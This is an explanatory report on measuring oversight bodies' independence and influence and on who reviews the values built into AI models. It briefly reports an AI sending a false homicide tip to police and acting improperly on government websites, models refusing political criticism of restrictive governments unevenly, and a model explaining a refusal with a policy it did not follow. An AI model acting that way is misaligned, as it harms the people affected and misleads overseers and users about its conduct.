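Stanford measured the influence of its ethics review by surveying researchers whose grants depended on it. Few oversight bodies have much better evidence of their influence. Scholars can use statutes and charters to score a body's formal independence, but these scores poorly predict how the body behaves. Influence is harder to measure because nobody can observe what the people or organizations a body oversees would have done without it.

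### Gilardi's index of formal independence

The political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi wanted to test why governments hand power to regulators they do not control. To score their independence, he adapted an index that economists had built for central banks. *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies* (Gilardi, 2002) sets out 21 questions about the law, in five groups.

| Group | Questions | Example | Weight of each question |
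|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the agency | 6 | How long is the term? | 1/30 |
| Management board | 6 | On what grounds can a member lose the post? | 1/30 |
| Relations with government and parliament | 4 | Who, other than a court, can overturn a decision? | 1/20 |
| Money and organisation | 4 | Where does the budget come from? | 1/20 |
| Regulatory powers | 1 | Does the agency share its powers? | 1/5 |

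Each answer earns between 0 and 1. A term of more than eight years scores 1, a five-year term 0.6, and a post with no fixed term 0. Gilardi averaged the answers within each group and then averaged the five groups:

Index = (head + board + relations + money + powers) / 5

He scored 33 regulators in seven West European countries. The Belgian and Italian energy regulators scored highest, at 0.75, followed by Oftel, the British telecoms regulator that Ofcom later replaced, at 0.74. Where a ministry regulated directly, as with German electricity, the score was 0.

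Gilardi weighted the groups equally because he thought any choice of weights would be arbitrary. But the groups contain different numbers of questions, so individual questions have very unequal weights. An agency loses 0.15 if it shares its powers with the government instead of holding them alone, but only 0.03 if the minister can dismiss its head at will instead of never. This difference is hard to defend, since the threat of dismissal is one of the most direct ways to influence a regulator.

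### Letting the data set the weights

In addition to criticising the weights, Hanretty and Koop (2012) argue in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies* that an agency's powers are not a measure of its independence, because it can have few powers and use them freely. They also object to giving low marks when a law is silent. Legislators may have left out a ban on ministers joining a regulator's board simply because nobody imagined one would. The steps between answers are not necessarily equal either. Allowing a first reappointment may reduce independence much more than allowing a second.

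Their alternative borrows a method from educational testing. An examiner cannot see a pupil's knowledge directly, but can infer it from the pattern of answers, and can also discover which questions are bad ones. Hanretty and Koop treated formal independence as a hidden quantity of this kind, called a latent trait, and surveyed 175 regulators about their legal provisions. For each agency and question, the model is:

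Tendency to give a high-independence answer = a + b × (agency's independence) + error

The number b measures how well a question separates more independent agencies from less independent ones, so it works as that question's weight. The model also estimates how much independence each possible answer indicates, so the steps between answers no longer have to be equal.

Hanretty and Koop dropped four questions because their b was close to zero or negative. These covered who appoints the head, who appoints the board, what the agency must report to the legislature, and whether it has exclusive powers. The length of board members' terms was especially informative.

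This is better than guessing, but the model can only detect which provisions tend to occur together. If legislators routinely copy a useless safeguard from one statute to the next along with useful ones, the useless one will get a high weight. Hanretty and Koop accept that the method of appointment might still affect how independent an agency is in practice.

### How loosely practice follows the law

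Martino Maggetti tried to measure de facto independence directly. He looked at how often a regulator was in contact with politicians or the regulated industry, how often people moved between them, whether nominations were partisan, and who influenced the regulator's budget. He scored independence from politicians and independence from the regulated companies separately.

Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, compared the formal scores of 16 regulators with their de facto independence from politicians. The best-fitting line was:

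De facto independence = 0.32 + 0.37 × formal independence

Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, concluded that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for a regulator to be independent in practice. It accounted for only 5% of the variation in practical independence. Sweden's financial regulator had high formal independence but low independence in practice, while Germany's was more independent than its statute suggested. A regulator's age and its membership of European networks of regulators also mattered.

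Sixteen regulators are too few to settle the question, because the margin of error is so wide that the true slope could be zero or one. Hanretty and Koop's revised scores fit Maggetti's slightly better, with a correlation of 0.34 instead of 0.23, but neither correlation is statistically significant.

A larger study, *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2016), examined about 700 senior appointments to more than 100 West European regulators. The more formal independence an agency had, the more likely its new leaders were to have ties to a governing party. Ministers have more reason to appoint an ally when they cannot give the regulator orders.

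Legal protection still has some value. Ennser-Jedenastik also cites Hanretty and Koop's finding that the heads of formally independent agencies were less likely to leave after a change of government. Secure terms may protect a regulator from the next government while giving the current one a stronger motive to choose the regulator carefully.

### INDIREG, a tool for media regulators

In 2011 a study for the European Commission produced INDIREG, a scoring tool for broadcasting regulators. *Measuring independence* (Irion and Ledger, 2013) explains that the tool estimates the risk that outsiders will influence a regulator. Users answer one set of questions about the law and another about practice. Both sets cover five areas: status and powers, money, the autonomy of decision-makers, knowledge, and accountability.

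Each area is worth up to 100 points. Under autonomy, for example, a regulator earns 13 points in the legal set if the law allows dismissal only on listed, objective grounds. It earns 25 points in the practical set if no board member has lost their post on other grounds in the past five years. A chart overlays the two sets of results to show any gap between law and practice.

The researchers chose the weights themselves, and some answers depend on who gives them. For example, whether a budget is "sufficient" is a matter of opinion, so Irion and Ledger recommend that a panel of people with different interests answer together. Regulators have mostly scored themselves. Of the 16 that replied to a 2013 survey, 12 had used the tool, and none knew of an outsider who had applied it to a regulator.

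The tool's results also need interpretation. A trial on Ofcom flagged that a minister appoints its board. British experts were unconcerned, because official principles require ministers to appoint on merit. The dispute over Paul Dacre's candidacy for chair in 2021 suggests they dismissed the warning too easily.

### Scoring Ofcom and the Oversight Board

The scores below are illustrative and use six of Gilardi's questions, from three of his groups. The first column for the Oversight Board follows his wording, which concerns independence from government, and the second replaces the government with Meta.

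| Question | Ofcom | Board, original wording | Board, with Meta as the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of term | 0.40 (four years for the last chair) | 0.20 (three years) | 0.20 |
| Who appoints | 0.00 (a minister) | 1.00 (no politician involved) | 0.75 (members choose, but trustees picked by Meta must agree) |
| Dismissal | 0.67 (limited grounds) | 0.67 (breach of the code of conduct) | 0.67 |
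| Renewal | 0.00 (more than once) | 0.00 (twice) | 0.00 |
| *Average for members* | *0.27* | *0.47* | *0.41* |
| Who can overturn a decision | 1.00 (only courts) | 1.00 (nobody) | 1.00 |
| Source of budget | 1.00 (broadcasters' fees) | 1.00 (not the government) | 0.00 (Meta) |

Averaging the three groups gives:

- Ofcom: (0.27 + 1.00 + 1.00) / 3 = 0.76
- Board, original wording: (0.47 + 1.00 + 1.00) / 3 = 0.82
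- Board, with Meta as the government: (0.41 + 1.00 + 0.00) / 3 = 0.47

The Board scores higher than Ofcom on the original wording, but only because Meta is not a government. The adapted score of 0.47 is more sensible, though it depends heavily on how the answers are grouped. A plain average of the six answers removes most of Ofcom's lead, giving Ofcom 0.51 and the Board 0.44.

Several questions do not fit a body that a company created:

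- **Overturning decisions.** A full mark is too generous, because Meta can rewrite the rule behind a ruling.
- **Source of budget.** Ofcom scores 1.00 because the government does not pay for broadcasting regulation. The question does not ask whether whoever does pay can stop, as Meta can.
- **Reporting to parliament.** Gilardi gives full marks to an agency with no such duty. The Board would gain points for answering to no elected body.
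- **Other government jobs.** This question would have to ask about work for Meta instead.

A better list for bodies created by companies would also cover whether the company can withhold evidence, block a wider remit or let the body's funding run out. INDIREG would not be a suitable alternative, since Irion and Ledger warn against using it on self-regulatory bodies.

### What the Board's 75% contains

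Even a body that scores well on independence may achieve little. Gilardi and Maggetti give the example of Britain's Financial Services Authority, which was independent in law and in practice and had more than 2,500 staff, but failed to prevent the financial crisis of 2008. Influence must therefore be measured separately, usually by the implementation rate.

Shiffman, Miller and colleagues describe how the Oversight Board tracks its recommendations in *Burden of Proof*. In its first year, the Board recorded only whether Meta said it would follow a recommendation. The Board then hired a team to check whether it had, and now counts a recommendation as demonstrably implemented only if Meta has published proof.

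The categories in the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) show what the usual figure of about 75% contains. On 18 August 2025 they stood as follows:

| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Fully implemented, with published proof | 60 |
| Partly implemented, with published proof | 47 |
| In progress | 89 |
| Meta reports it as done or as existing work, without published proof | 47 |
| Declined, including after a feasibility study | 46 |
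| Omitted or reframed by Meta | 26 |

These add up to 315, although the report gives a total of 317. The first four categories make up 77% of the 315, close to the Board's headline figure. Stricter definitions give much lower rates:

- Leaving out work in progress: (60 + 47 + 47) / 315 = 49%
- Counting only what Meta has proved, in full or in part: (60 + 47) / 315 = 34%
- Counting only full implementation with proof: 60 / 315 = 19%

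The lowest figure is not necessarily the most accurate, because Meta may finish the work in progress and some of its unproved reports are probably true. Also removing the 89 unfinished recommendations from the total gives 107 out of 226, or 47%, which is probably the fairest single figure. By this measure, Meta had demonstrably carried out, at least in part, just under half of the recommendations on which it had finished work or refused to act.

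Meta and the Oversight Board also count implemented recommendations differently. Meta's label "Complete" covers both partial and full implementation, according to its *Oversight Board recommendations*. But the Board was more lenient than Meta on one recommendation, which asked the company to explain how users can make their intent clear when they discuss dangerous people or organisations. The Board listed it as implemented, while Meta described its response as partial.

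A body can raise its implementation rate by recommending changes that are easy to make and easy to prove. Anyone can see whether Meta has changed the wording of a public rule, but only Meta's internal data can show whether moderators apply it differently. Shiffman and colleagues report that, in December 2023, 51% of the recommendations with proof of implementation concerned the content of Meta's policies and 29% concerned enforcement. Among those in progress, 47% concerned enforcement. Weighting recommendations by the number of people they affect would help, but someone would have to choose the weights, as with Gilardi's index.

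Meta referred only eight cases to the Board in 2024, but it also controls which subjects the Board's separate policy opinions cover. The Board selects most other cases for their importance, so the share of Meta's decisions it overturns cannot show how often Meta makes mistakes.

### What would Meta have done anyway?

If Meta carries out a recommendation in full and proves it, the Board's influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the Board. That second outcome, called the counterfactual, is unobserved.

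In May 2024 Meta began labelling AI-generated content after the Oversight Board recommended it. According to the Board, Facebook users viewed more than 360 million labelled items over 29 days that October. But TikTok and YouTube introduced AI labels at around the same time without a similar board, so Meta might well have done the same without the recommendation, perhaps later or in a different form. The 360 million figure measures the policy's reach, and the Board's share of the credit could be anything from nearly all to very little.

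Meta describes some of the Board's recommendations as work it already does. Even if that description is accurate, the Board may have had no influence on that work, so counting these recommendations as successes gives the Board credit for agreeing with Meta.

The opposite error is also possible, because a tracker, like a research ethics board's files, leaves out bad plans that people dropped in advance.

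### Why did Ofcom's published decisions fall?

Counts of decisions are just as ambiguous. Ofcom published 142 editorial decisions in 2019 and 36 in 2025, according to Chris Banatvala, its founding director of standards, in The New World's *GB News Scandal*. He believes Ofcom has stopped enforcing its rules properly, but the fall could also mean that broadcasters behaved better or that Ofcom published a smaller share of its decisions.

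| Explanation | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| Better compliance | Reviewers who check random programmes from both years find fewer breaches in 2025 |
| Weaker enforcement | Reviewers find as many breaches, but Ofcom investigated fewer of them |
| Changed publication practice | Ofcom's internal records contain as many decisions as before |

Banatvala's best evidence comes from complaints by people who say a programme treated them unfairly or invaded their privacy. The number of these complaints stayed roughly stable, but the number of decisions Ofcom published fell from an average of 37 a year to three. Ofcom is legally required to publish its decision when it investigates such a complaint, so a change in publication practice is unlikely to explain the fall. Ofcom must have been dismissing nearly all of these complaints at an early stage.

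This supports his view, although the complaints may also have become weaker. The evidence is less conclusive on impartiality, because Ofcom's 2025 defeat in court narrowed what it could treat as a breach. Reviewers comparing the two years would have to interpret the rules the same way for both.

### Better ways to measure influence

**Before-and-after comparison** is more convincing with a comparison group. Without one, the Board could not tell whether posts containing "shaheed" rose by 19.5% because of Meta's new rule or because of war. Researchers could also count posts containing another Arabic word that is common in war reporting and that Meta had never restricted. If those posts rose by 15%, the new rule would account for only about 4.5 percentage points of the increase. If they did not rise, the Board's case would be much stronger. The method works only if use of the two words would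 otherwise have followed the same trend.

**Process tracing** follows a single decision through documents and interviews. For the AI labels, a researcher would ask whether Meta's engineers had planned them before the Board's ruling, who cited the ruling in meetings, and what changed in the design afterwards. Plans dated before the ruling could show that the Board merely endorsed an existing project. The method suits bodies that issue few important recommendations, but researchers need access to internal papers, and staff may flatter the body if they know it will read the results.

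**Blind duplicate review** tests the body itself. Two panels judge the same cases without knowing each other's verdicts, which would reveal the kind of inconsistency that researchers found when 43 veterans' clinics reviewed one study. Simple agreement can mislead when most complaints fail. Suppose each panel upholds 10 of 100 complaints and they agree on 90. They would agree on 82 by chance alone, so statisticians use a corrected measure called kappa:

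Kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no better than chance. Here the panels upheld only five of the same complaints, so they were much less consistent than 90% agreement suggests. Even consistent panels can share a bias. Reviewers could also judge transcripts with the channel's name removed, to test the charge that Ofcom treats GB News more leniently than the BBC.

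**Audits of outcomes** examine what the body is supposed to improve. An auditor might check the accuracy of a random sample of newspaper articles, including those that nobody complained about. Standards for judging such outcomes are rare. A former head of Impress told Steel and colleagues that press regulators lacked empirical benchmarks for their own effectiveness.

On the Board's recommendation, Meta lets users avoid a penalty for a first, less serious violation by completing an educational exercise. Nearly three million people started the exercise in three months in 2025, and more than 80% of them finished, but those figures don't show whether it changed anyone's behaviour. Meta could run a particularly strong audit by offering the exercise to a random half of first offenders and comparing how often each half breaks the rules again. The Board often asks for data on repeat violations, but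 Shiffman and colleagues report that Meta is often reluctant to share what the Board requests, citing privacy and security.

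## Who reviews the values AI companies build into their models now?

AI developers have no equivalent of Meta's Oversight Board for the values in their models. As of December 2026, almost all the outside scrutiny they face concerns safety and security, such as whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. The developer's own staff still decide how a model should discuss abortion, or whether it should help a tobacco company. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a body above the staff that could in theory object. Some governments also care what models say about politics, but they have their own political aims.

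### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to explain who controls it. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special Class T share, which pays nothing but lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) puts that majority at four of the seven current directors.

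The seven co-founders hold another special share through their own company. It carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. The founders lose this share if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

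Anthropic says existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with" the company. The founders helped choose the first trustees. Anthropic looks for trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four trustees in office in October 2026 came from global health, national security, economics and physics, and a fifth seat was empty.

On paper this is more independent than the trust above the Oversight Board, whose trustees Meta appoints. But Anthropic's trustees serve terms of only one year, which would score poorly on Gilardi's index. Shortly before the share sale, the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the agreement governing the trust was not public, so outsiders could not check its rules on removal. One of the trust's four board seats was also vacant at that time, so the trust's directors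 made up only half the board, and the chief executive could break a tie.

Other people can also change the trust's powers. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said large enough supermajorities of shareholders could do so without the trustees' consent. The 2026 filing adds a class of stock for employees, which votes only on certain limited matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker emphasises that any change would be difficult because several parties would have to agree. If Mowshowitz is right, though, the parties whose agreement matters most are the people the trust oversees.

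The trust's purpose is broad enough to include value choices. Anthropic (2026) calls it a check on how the company develops and deploys AI, and directors chosen by the trust could tell managers to rewrite Claude's constitution. But Anthropic describes the trust's powers as choosing directors and giving advice, not approving the constitution. Kevin Frazier, who directs a law and AI programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board even on releasing a dangerous model. The board does have a safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

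### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's business, although it owns only 26%. A memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general confirms that the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures and, as Stokel-Walker explains, stop the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. The power to stop a release is more specific than any Anthropic describes for its trust, and the attorney general's involvement would make it hard for OpenAI to drop that power quietly.

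The foundation and the company are not fully separate, because many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly addressed this by having the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serve only on the foundation's board. Ordinarily, a group of staff assesses a model's risks, and chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release.

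The OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023 is a warning about relying on formal powers. The board used its strongest legal power when it dismissed him, but employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety, so the episode doesn't show what would happen if the present committee blocked a model.

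The committee's remit is safety and security, so it could probably intervene if OpenAI weakened the Model Spec's rule against helping to build a bomb. To object to how ChatGPT discusses immigration, it would have to define "safety" very broadly. The foundation could still replace the company's directors over such an issue, but that would be an extreme response to a few paragraphs of the Model Spec.

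Google, Meta and xAI have no comparable body above their boards.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's preferred name for AI). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) as signatories. The commitments are voluntary, though CBS News quotes a description of them as "morally binding" (*Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*).

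The signatories accepted four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by each company's board (Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). They also promised safeguards against AI systems gaining unauthorized access to computers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

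In December the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The auditors' job is to "monitor model safety" (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before the standards for checking those controls are settled.

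An internal safety team answers to the company's managers, so it is not an oversight body. An outside auditor comes closer, but a company that hires its own auditor can look for a lenient one, much as a drug company can choose among commercial review boards. The Accord's published aims concern safety and security. They do not include testing whether a model treats political questions as the company's own rules require, though an auditor could do this.

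The administration's firmest demand is also about security. In autumn 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police and had interacted improperly with government websites. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the White House then told AI companies that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional". Open Magazine had reported that the White House was considering making the Accord binding, but VandeHei and Allen wrote three weeks later that Trump had no interest in new regulations.

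### The planned standards body

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also want to set up their own body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 called for an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. He modelled the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

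The law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, an industry body supervised by a federal agency. The three AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The White House drafted an order for a public-private body, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. The companies now intend to go ahead without government oversight and hope to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*).

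In late September the companies were still designing it. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, lists its intended tasks:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- writing rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- turning the companies' earlier voluntary promises into working standards
- accrediting auditors

The companies had not decided who could join, or whether the body would run tests itself or leave them to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round.

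The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly forming would concentrate on testing and audits, not general ethical guidelines, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). It would therefore not review most choices about AI values, which may be for the best. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. If those companies agreed on how models should discuss religion or abortion, his accusation would be much stronger, and customers would lose the ability to choose among their models for different approaches to these topics.

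There is also a practical reason to begin with safety. In *Lawfare Daily* (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), Elham Tabassi, a former adviser at the US standards agency NIST, argues that an AI regulator has to develop its measurement methods while using them. She adds that when a model passes a test, the public takes this to mean that it is safe. A pass for "fairness" could mislead people even more, because they disagree about what fairness is.

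The US government's own tests are narrow as well. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, said on the same podcast in August that the evaluations leading developers were undergoing with the White House covered only cybersecurity risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested for political content, but in Chinese models. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives more often than American models did.

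### What the EU can examine

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission legal powers that no American reviewer has. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents about a general-purpose model, test it, and restrict it or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act requires developers to document their main design choices, the reasons for them and what a model is designed to optimise for. The Commission could therefore ask a company to explain some of its choices about a model's values, but it could not fine the company merely for giving a morally weak explanation.

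The Commission's power over a model's behaviour depends mostly on "systemic risk", which the Act ties to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The term covers serious harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model that steered millions of voters towards one party could plausibly qualify, but one that leaned slightly towards one side of the debate on assisted dying probably would not.

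The code of practice that developers can use to show compliance similarly singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the risk closest to politics, but a model can openly take a contested position without manipulating anyone.

### Governments that review political content

In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that developers should not build into their models. It lets developers disclose the ideological judgements they have made through documents such as a model's specification.

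This applies to value choices directly, but only as a condition of purchase. An agency can end a contract, but the developer can still sell the same model to everybody else. The danger, as with the FCC and ABC, is that officials could use a valuable contract to pressure a company whose model gives answers they dislike.

China goes much further, requiring generative AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values" under rules in force since August 2023. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. This amounts to broad prior review of political values by reviewers who are not independent of the government.

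### The Oversight Board's search for AI work

The Oversight Board has tried to offer AI companies more independent guidance. Its members argue that their years of interpreting Meta's content rules would help them guide developers of generative AI. But Meta had not moved forward with the idea by May 2026, according to *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026), which relies on reporting by Engadget.

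The Board cannot take on new clients unless Meta agrees to change the Board's legal documents. A spokesperson said that the Board and Meta were discussing the Board's future role in AI governance but had made no decisions. Meta had the stronger position in these talks because the Board had not yet received part of its money for 2028.

Meta's consent alone would not let the Oversight Board review other companies' models. OpenAI or Google would also have to accept rulings from a body that a competitor created and paid for. The Board does not review the values in Meta's own models either. It can rule on AI-generated posts, but its charter gives it no power over the rules for Meta's chatbots.

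### Can anyone order a change to a constitution or specification?

No outside body has clear power to order Anthropic or OpenAI to change the moral or political parts of its published document, and the closest powers are indirect.

| Body | Could it force a change? | Must the company answer its criticism? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | Only through the directors it elects | No published duty |
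| OpenAI's foundation | Through the directors, or through its committee where safety is at stake | The company must carry out the committee's safety orders |
| Auditors under the Accord | No | No published duty |
| Planned standards body | No such power proposed | Not settled |
| European Commission | Indirectly, to reduce a systemic risk | Yes, if it formally requests information |
| US agencies as customers | No, but they can end a contract | Only as a contract requires |
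| Meta's Oversight Board | No | No |

Suppose OpenAI changed the Model Spec so that ChatGPT gave only the arguments for assisted dying, and a disability charity objected. The safety committee and the auditors could reasonably reply that this was not a safety matter. The Commission would first have to find a systemic risk, and a federal agency could complain only about the model it was buying. The charity could send OpenAI a comment, but the company could ignore it. If a British television channel had broadcast the same one-sided case, the charity could have complained to Ofcom and then asked a court to review Ofcom's decision.

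## Which features of these bodies carry over to AI, and which do not?

In July 2026 the Oversight Board published evidence that several widely used language models were much less willing to help people criticise repressive governments than governments that tolerate criticism. No developer had announced this value choice. Outsiders can measure the behaviour, but nobody has established its cause. It is a useful case for considering what older kinds of oversight body could do about AI.

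### Ten models and ten governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI with seven requests. Two requests were for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). Three were for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether the user should support a government. Two were for an argument justifying violence against the authorities and a violent limerick about them.

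The researchers classed Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey as restrictive because these countries enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States have no such laws or hardly enforce them. For each place the researchers chose four targets, such as the king by title and the king by name. They sent every request five times, in English, from an Australian internet address in March 2026. Of the 14,000 requests, 13,524 produced a usable response.

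The models refused 34% of the requests for critical material about restrictive governments and 14% of those about permissive ones. After allowing for differences among models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group. The plausible range, 2.8 to 27, is wide largely because the study covers only ten places. The models also differed greatly.

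| Model | Refusals, permissive governments | Refusals, restrictive governments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping. In one refusal it said it could not make such a flyer about any political leader, yet it produced all five against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, which does not apply in Australia.

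The models refused the other requests at nearly the same rates for both groups. They declined to give an opinion 41% of the time for each, and refused more than 90% of the violent requests. When they did give opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments, but more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries. They mentioned risk in their reasoning for 57% of the answers against protesting there, compared with 12% for permissive countries, so much of this advice may reflect caution about the user's safety. DeepSeek-V3 showed clearer favouritism, since all 60 of its opinions on China's authorities were favourable.

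The Board says it cannot identify a cause. The models may have learned associations from their training data, developers may have restricted them deliberately, or several safety methods may have interacted. The models' own explanations are not reliable evidence. The researchers also tested the underlying models, not the chatbots that most people use, and did not vary the language or the user's location.

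The results for Taiwan suggest that speech laws explain only part of the pattern. Taiwan protects political criticism, but Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests for critical material about it, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Some models may have learned to treat anything close to Chinese politics as sensitive. Gemini 3 Pro wrote all five flyers against Turkey's president.

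### What each kind of body could do about the flyers

| Body | What it could do | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Case-review board | Rule that a refusal was wrong and recommend a wider change | The conversation, the company's rules and tests of similar requests |
| Licensing regulator | Require equal treatment and penalise breaches | Legal access to models, training records and government requests |
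| Voluntary council | Agree a code and publish rulings against members | Members' test results, or the means to run its own tests |
| Advisory commission | Propose a rule for companies or legislators to adopt | Published tests and evidence of what the public thinks |
| Prior-review committee | Demand changes before release | The unreleased model, and time to test it |

A regulator could do the most, and it would only have to decide whether a model treats comparable governments alike, not how often it should write protest flyers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which refuses about a quarter of requests in both groups, would pass this test, as would Grok 4 Fast, which refuses none. Someone would still have to decide when a difference is justified, as with Ofcom's rules on impartiality. A developer might defend refusals by arguing that a flyer could send a user in Riyadh to prison, but that risk hardly justifies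 refusing a user in Brisbane.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, proposed a policy statement in July 2026 on companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) contrasts the agency's mostly hypothetical examples with the Board's data. But the agency is concerned with hidden motives, and the Board found no proof of any. A rule against unequal results would apply even when those results were unintended.

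A voluntary council could act faster than a legislature, but DeepSeek would have little reason to join, because Chinese law requires the company's public services to uphold official values.

With this study, the Board acted like an advisory commission. It recommended that developers disclose government requests that affect their models, publish a policy on handling such requests, and tell users when a legal restriction influences an answer. The Associated Press asked several AI companies about the study and got no immediate replies, according to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*. None of the six developers had to respond to the study, whereas Meta must respond when the Board rules on a post.

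### The proposals from inside the Oversight Board

Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to create bodies that rule on specific decisions. In addition to independence, they ask for three things that the flyer case puts to the test:

- **Representative members.** They should come from many regions, because the models are in use worldwide.
- **External standards.** These could be international human rights law or a constitution to which the company has committed itself in advance.
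- **Transparency.** The body should publish its reasons, and the company should have to answer its rulings and its advice in public.

In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a founding member of the Board gives an example of why outside standards matter. In February 2026, Anthropic largely dropped its pledge not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Its chief scientist said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were racing ahead.

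Human rights law suits the flyer case because it strongly protects political criticism. It helps much less with a tobacco company's business plan or with how to balance arguments on assisted dying. The speaker also differs. Carozza and Nossel (2025), in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media’s Tribulations*, note that social media disputes mainly concern what users may post, while chatbot disputes concern what the product tells the user. A model that refuses to write a flyer does not silence anyone, because the user can write it herself or try Grok. The refusal matters more when a business builds a product on the model and the user can't tell which model it is or choose another.

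In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Nossel objects that Anthropic's document tells Claude how to behave but promises users nothing. She wants users to have clear rules, an explanation when a decision materially affects them, and a way to contest harmful answers or unexplained refusals. She also wants an independent body to review how the company handles these matters.

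Nossel thinks Claude should be able to explain its own refusals, perhaps through something like the visible reasoning that some models produce. The Board's later study counts against this part of her plan, because a user who asked Claude Sonnet 4 why it would not criticise Xi might have been given a general policy that the model did not follow. The company would have to supply the explanation instead, and test whether it was true.

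Nossel and the other authors, like Yoshino and Lemos, have a stake in the Oversight Board, which is seeking work with AI companies while its funding after 2028 is uncertain. The Board is already preparing industry guidance on chatbots for teenagers through its *Governing Chatbots for 13* project, and a striking study of AI models helps advertise its services. But it published its prompts and methods, tested Meta's model in the same way as the others, and commissioned an outside review, so readers don't have to rely on its good faith.

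### Why sceptics doubt that the model will spread

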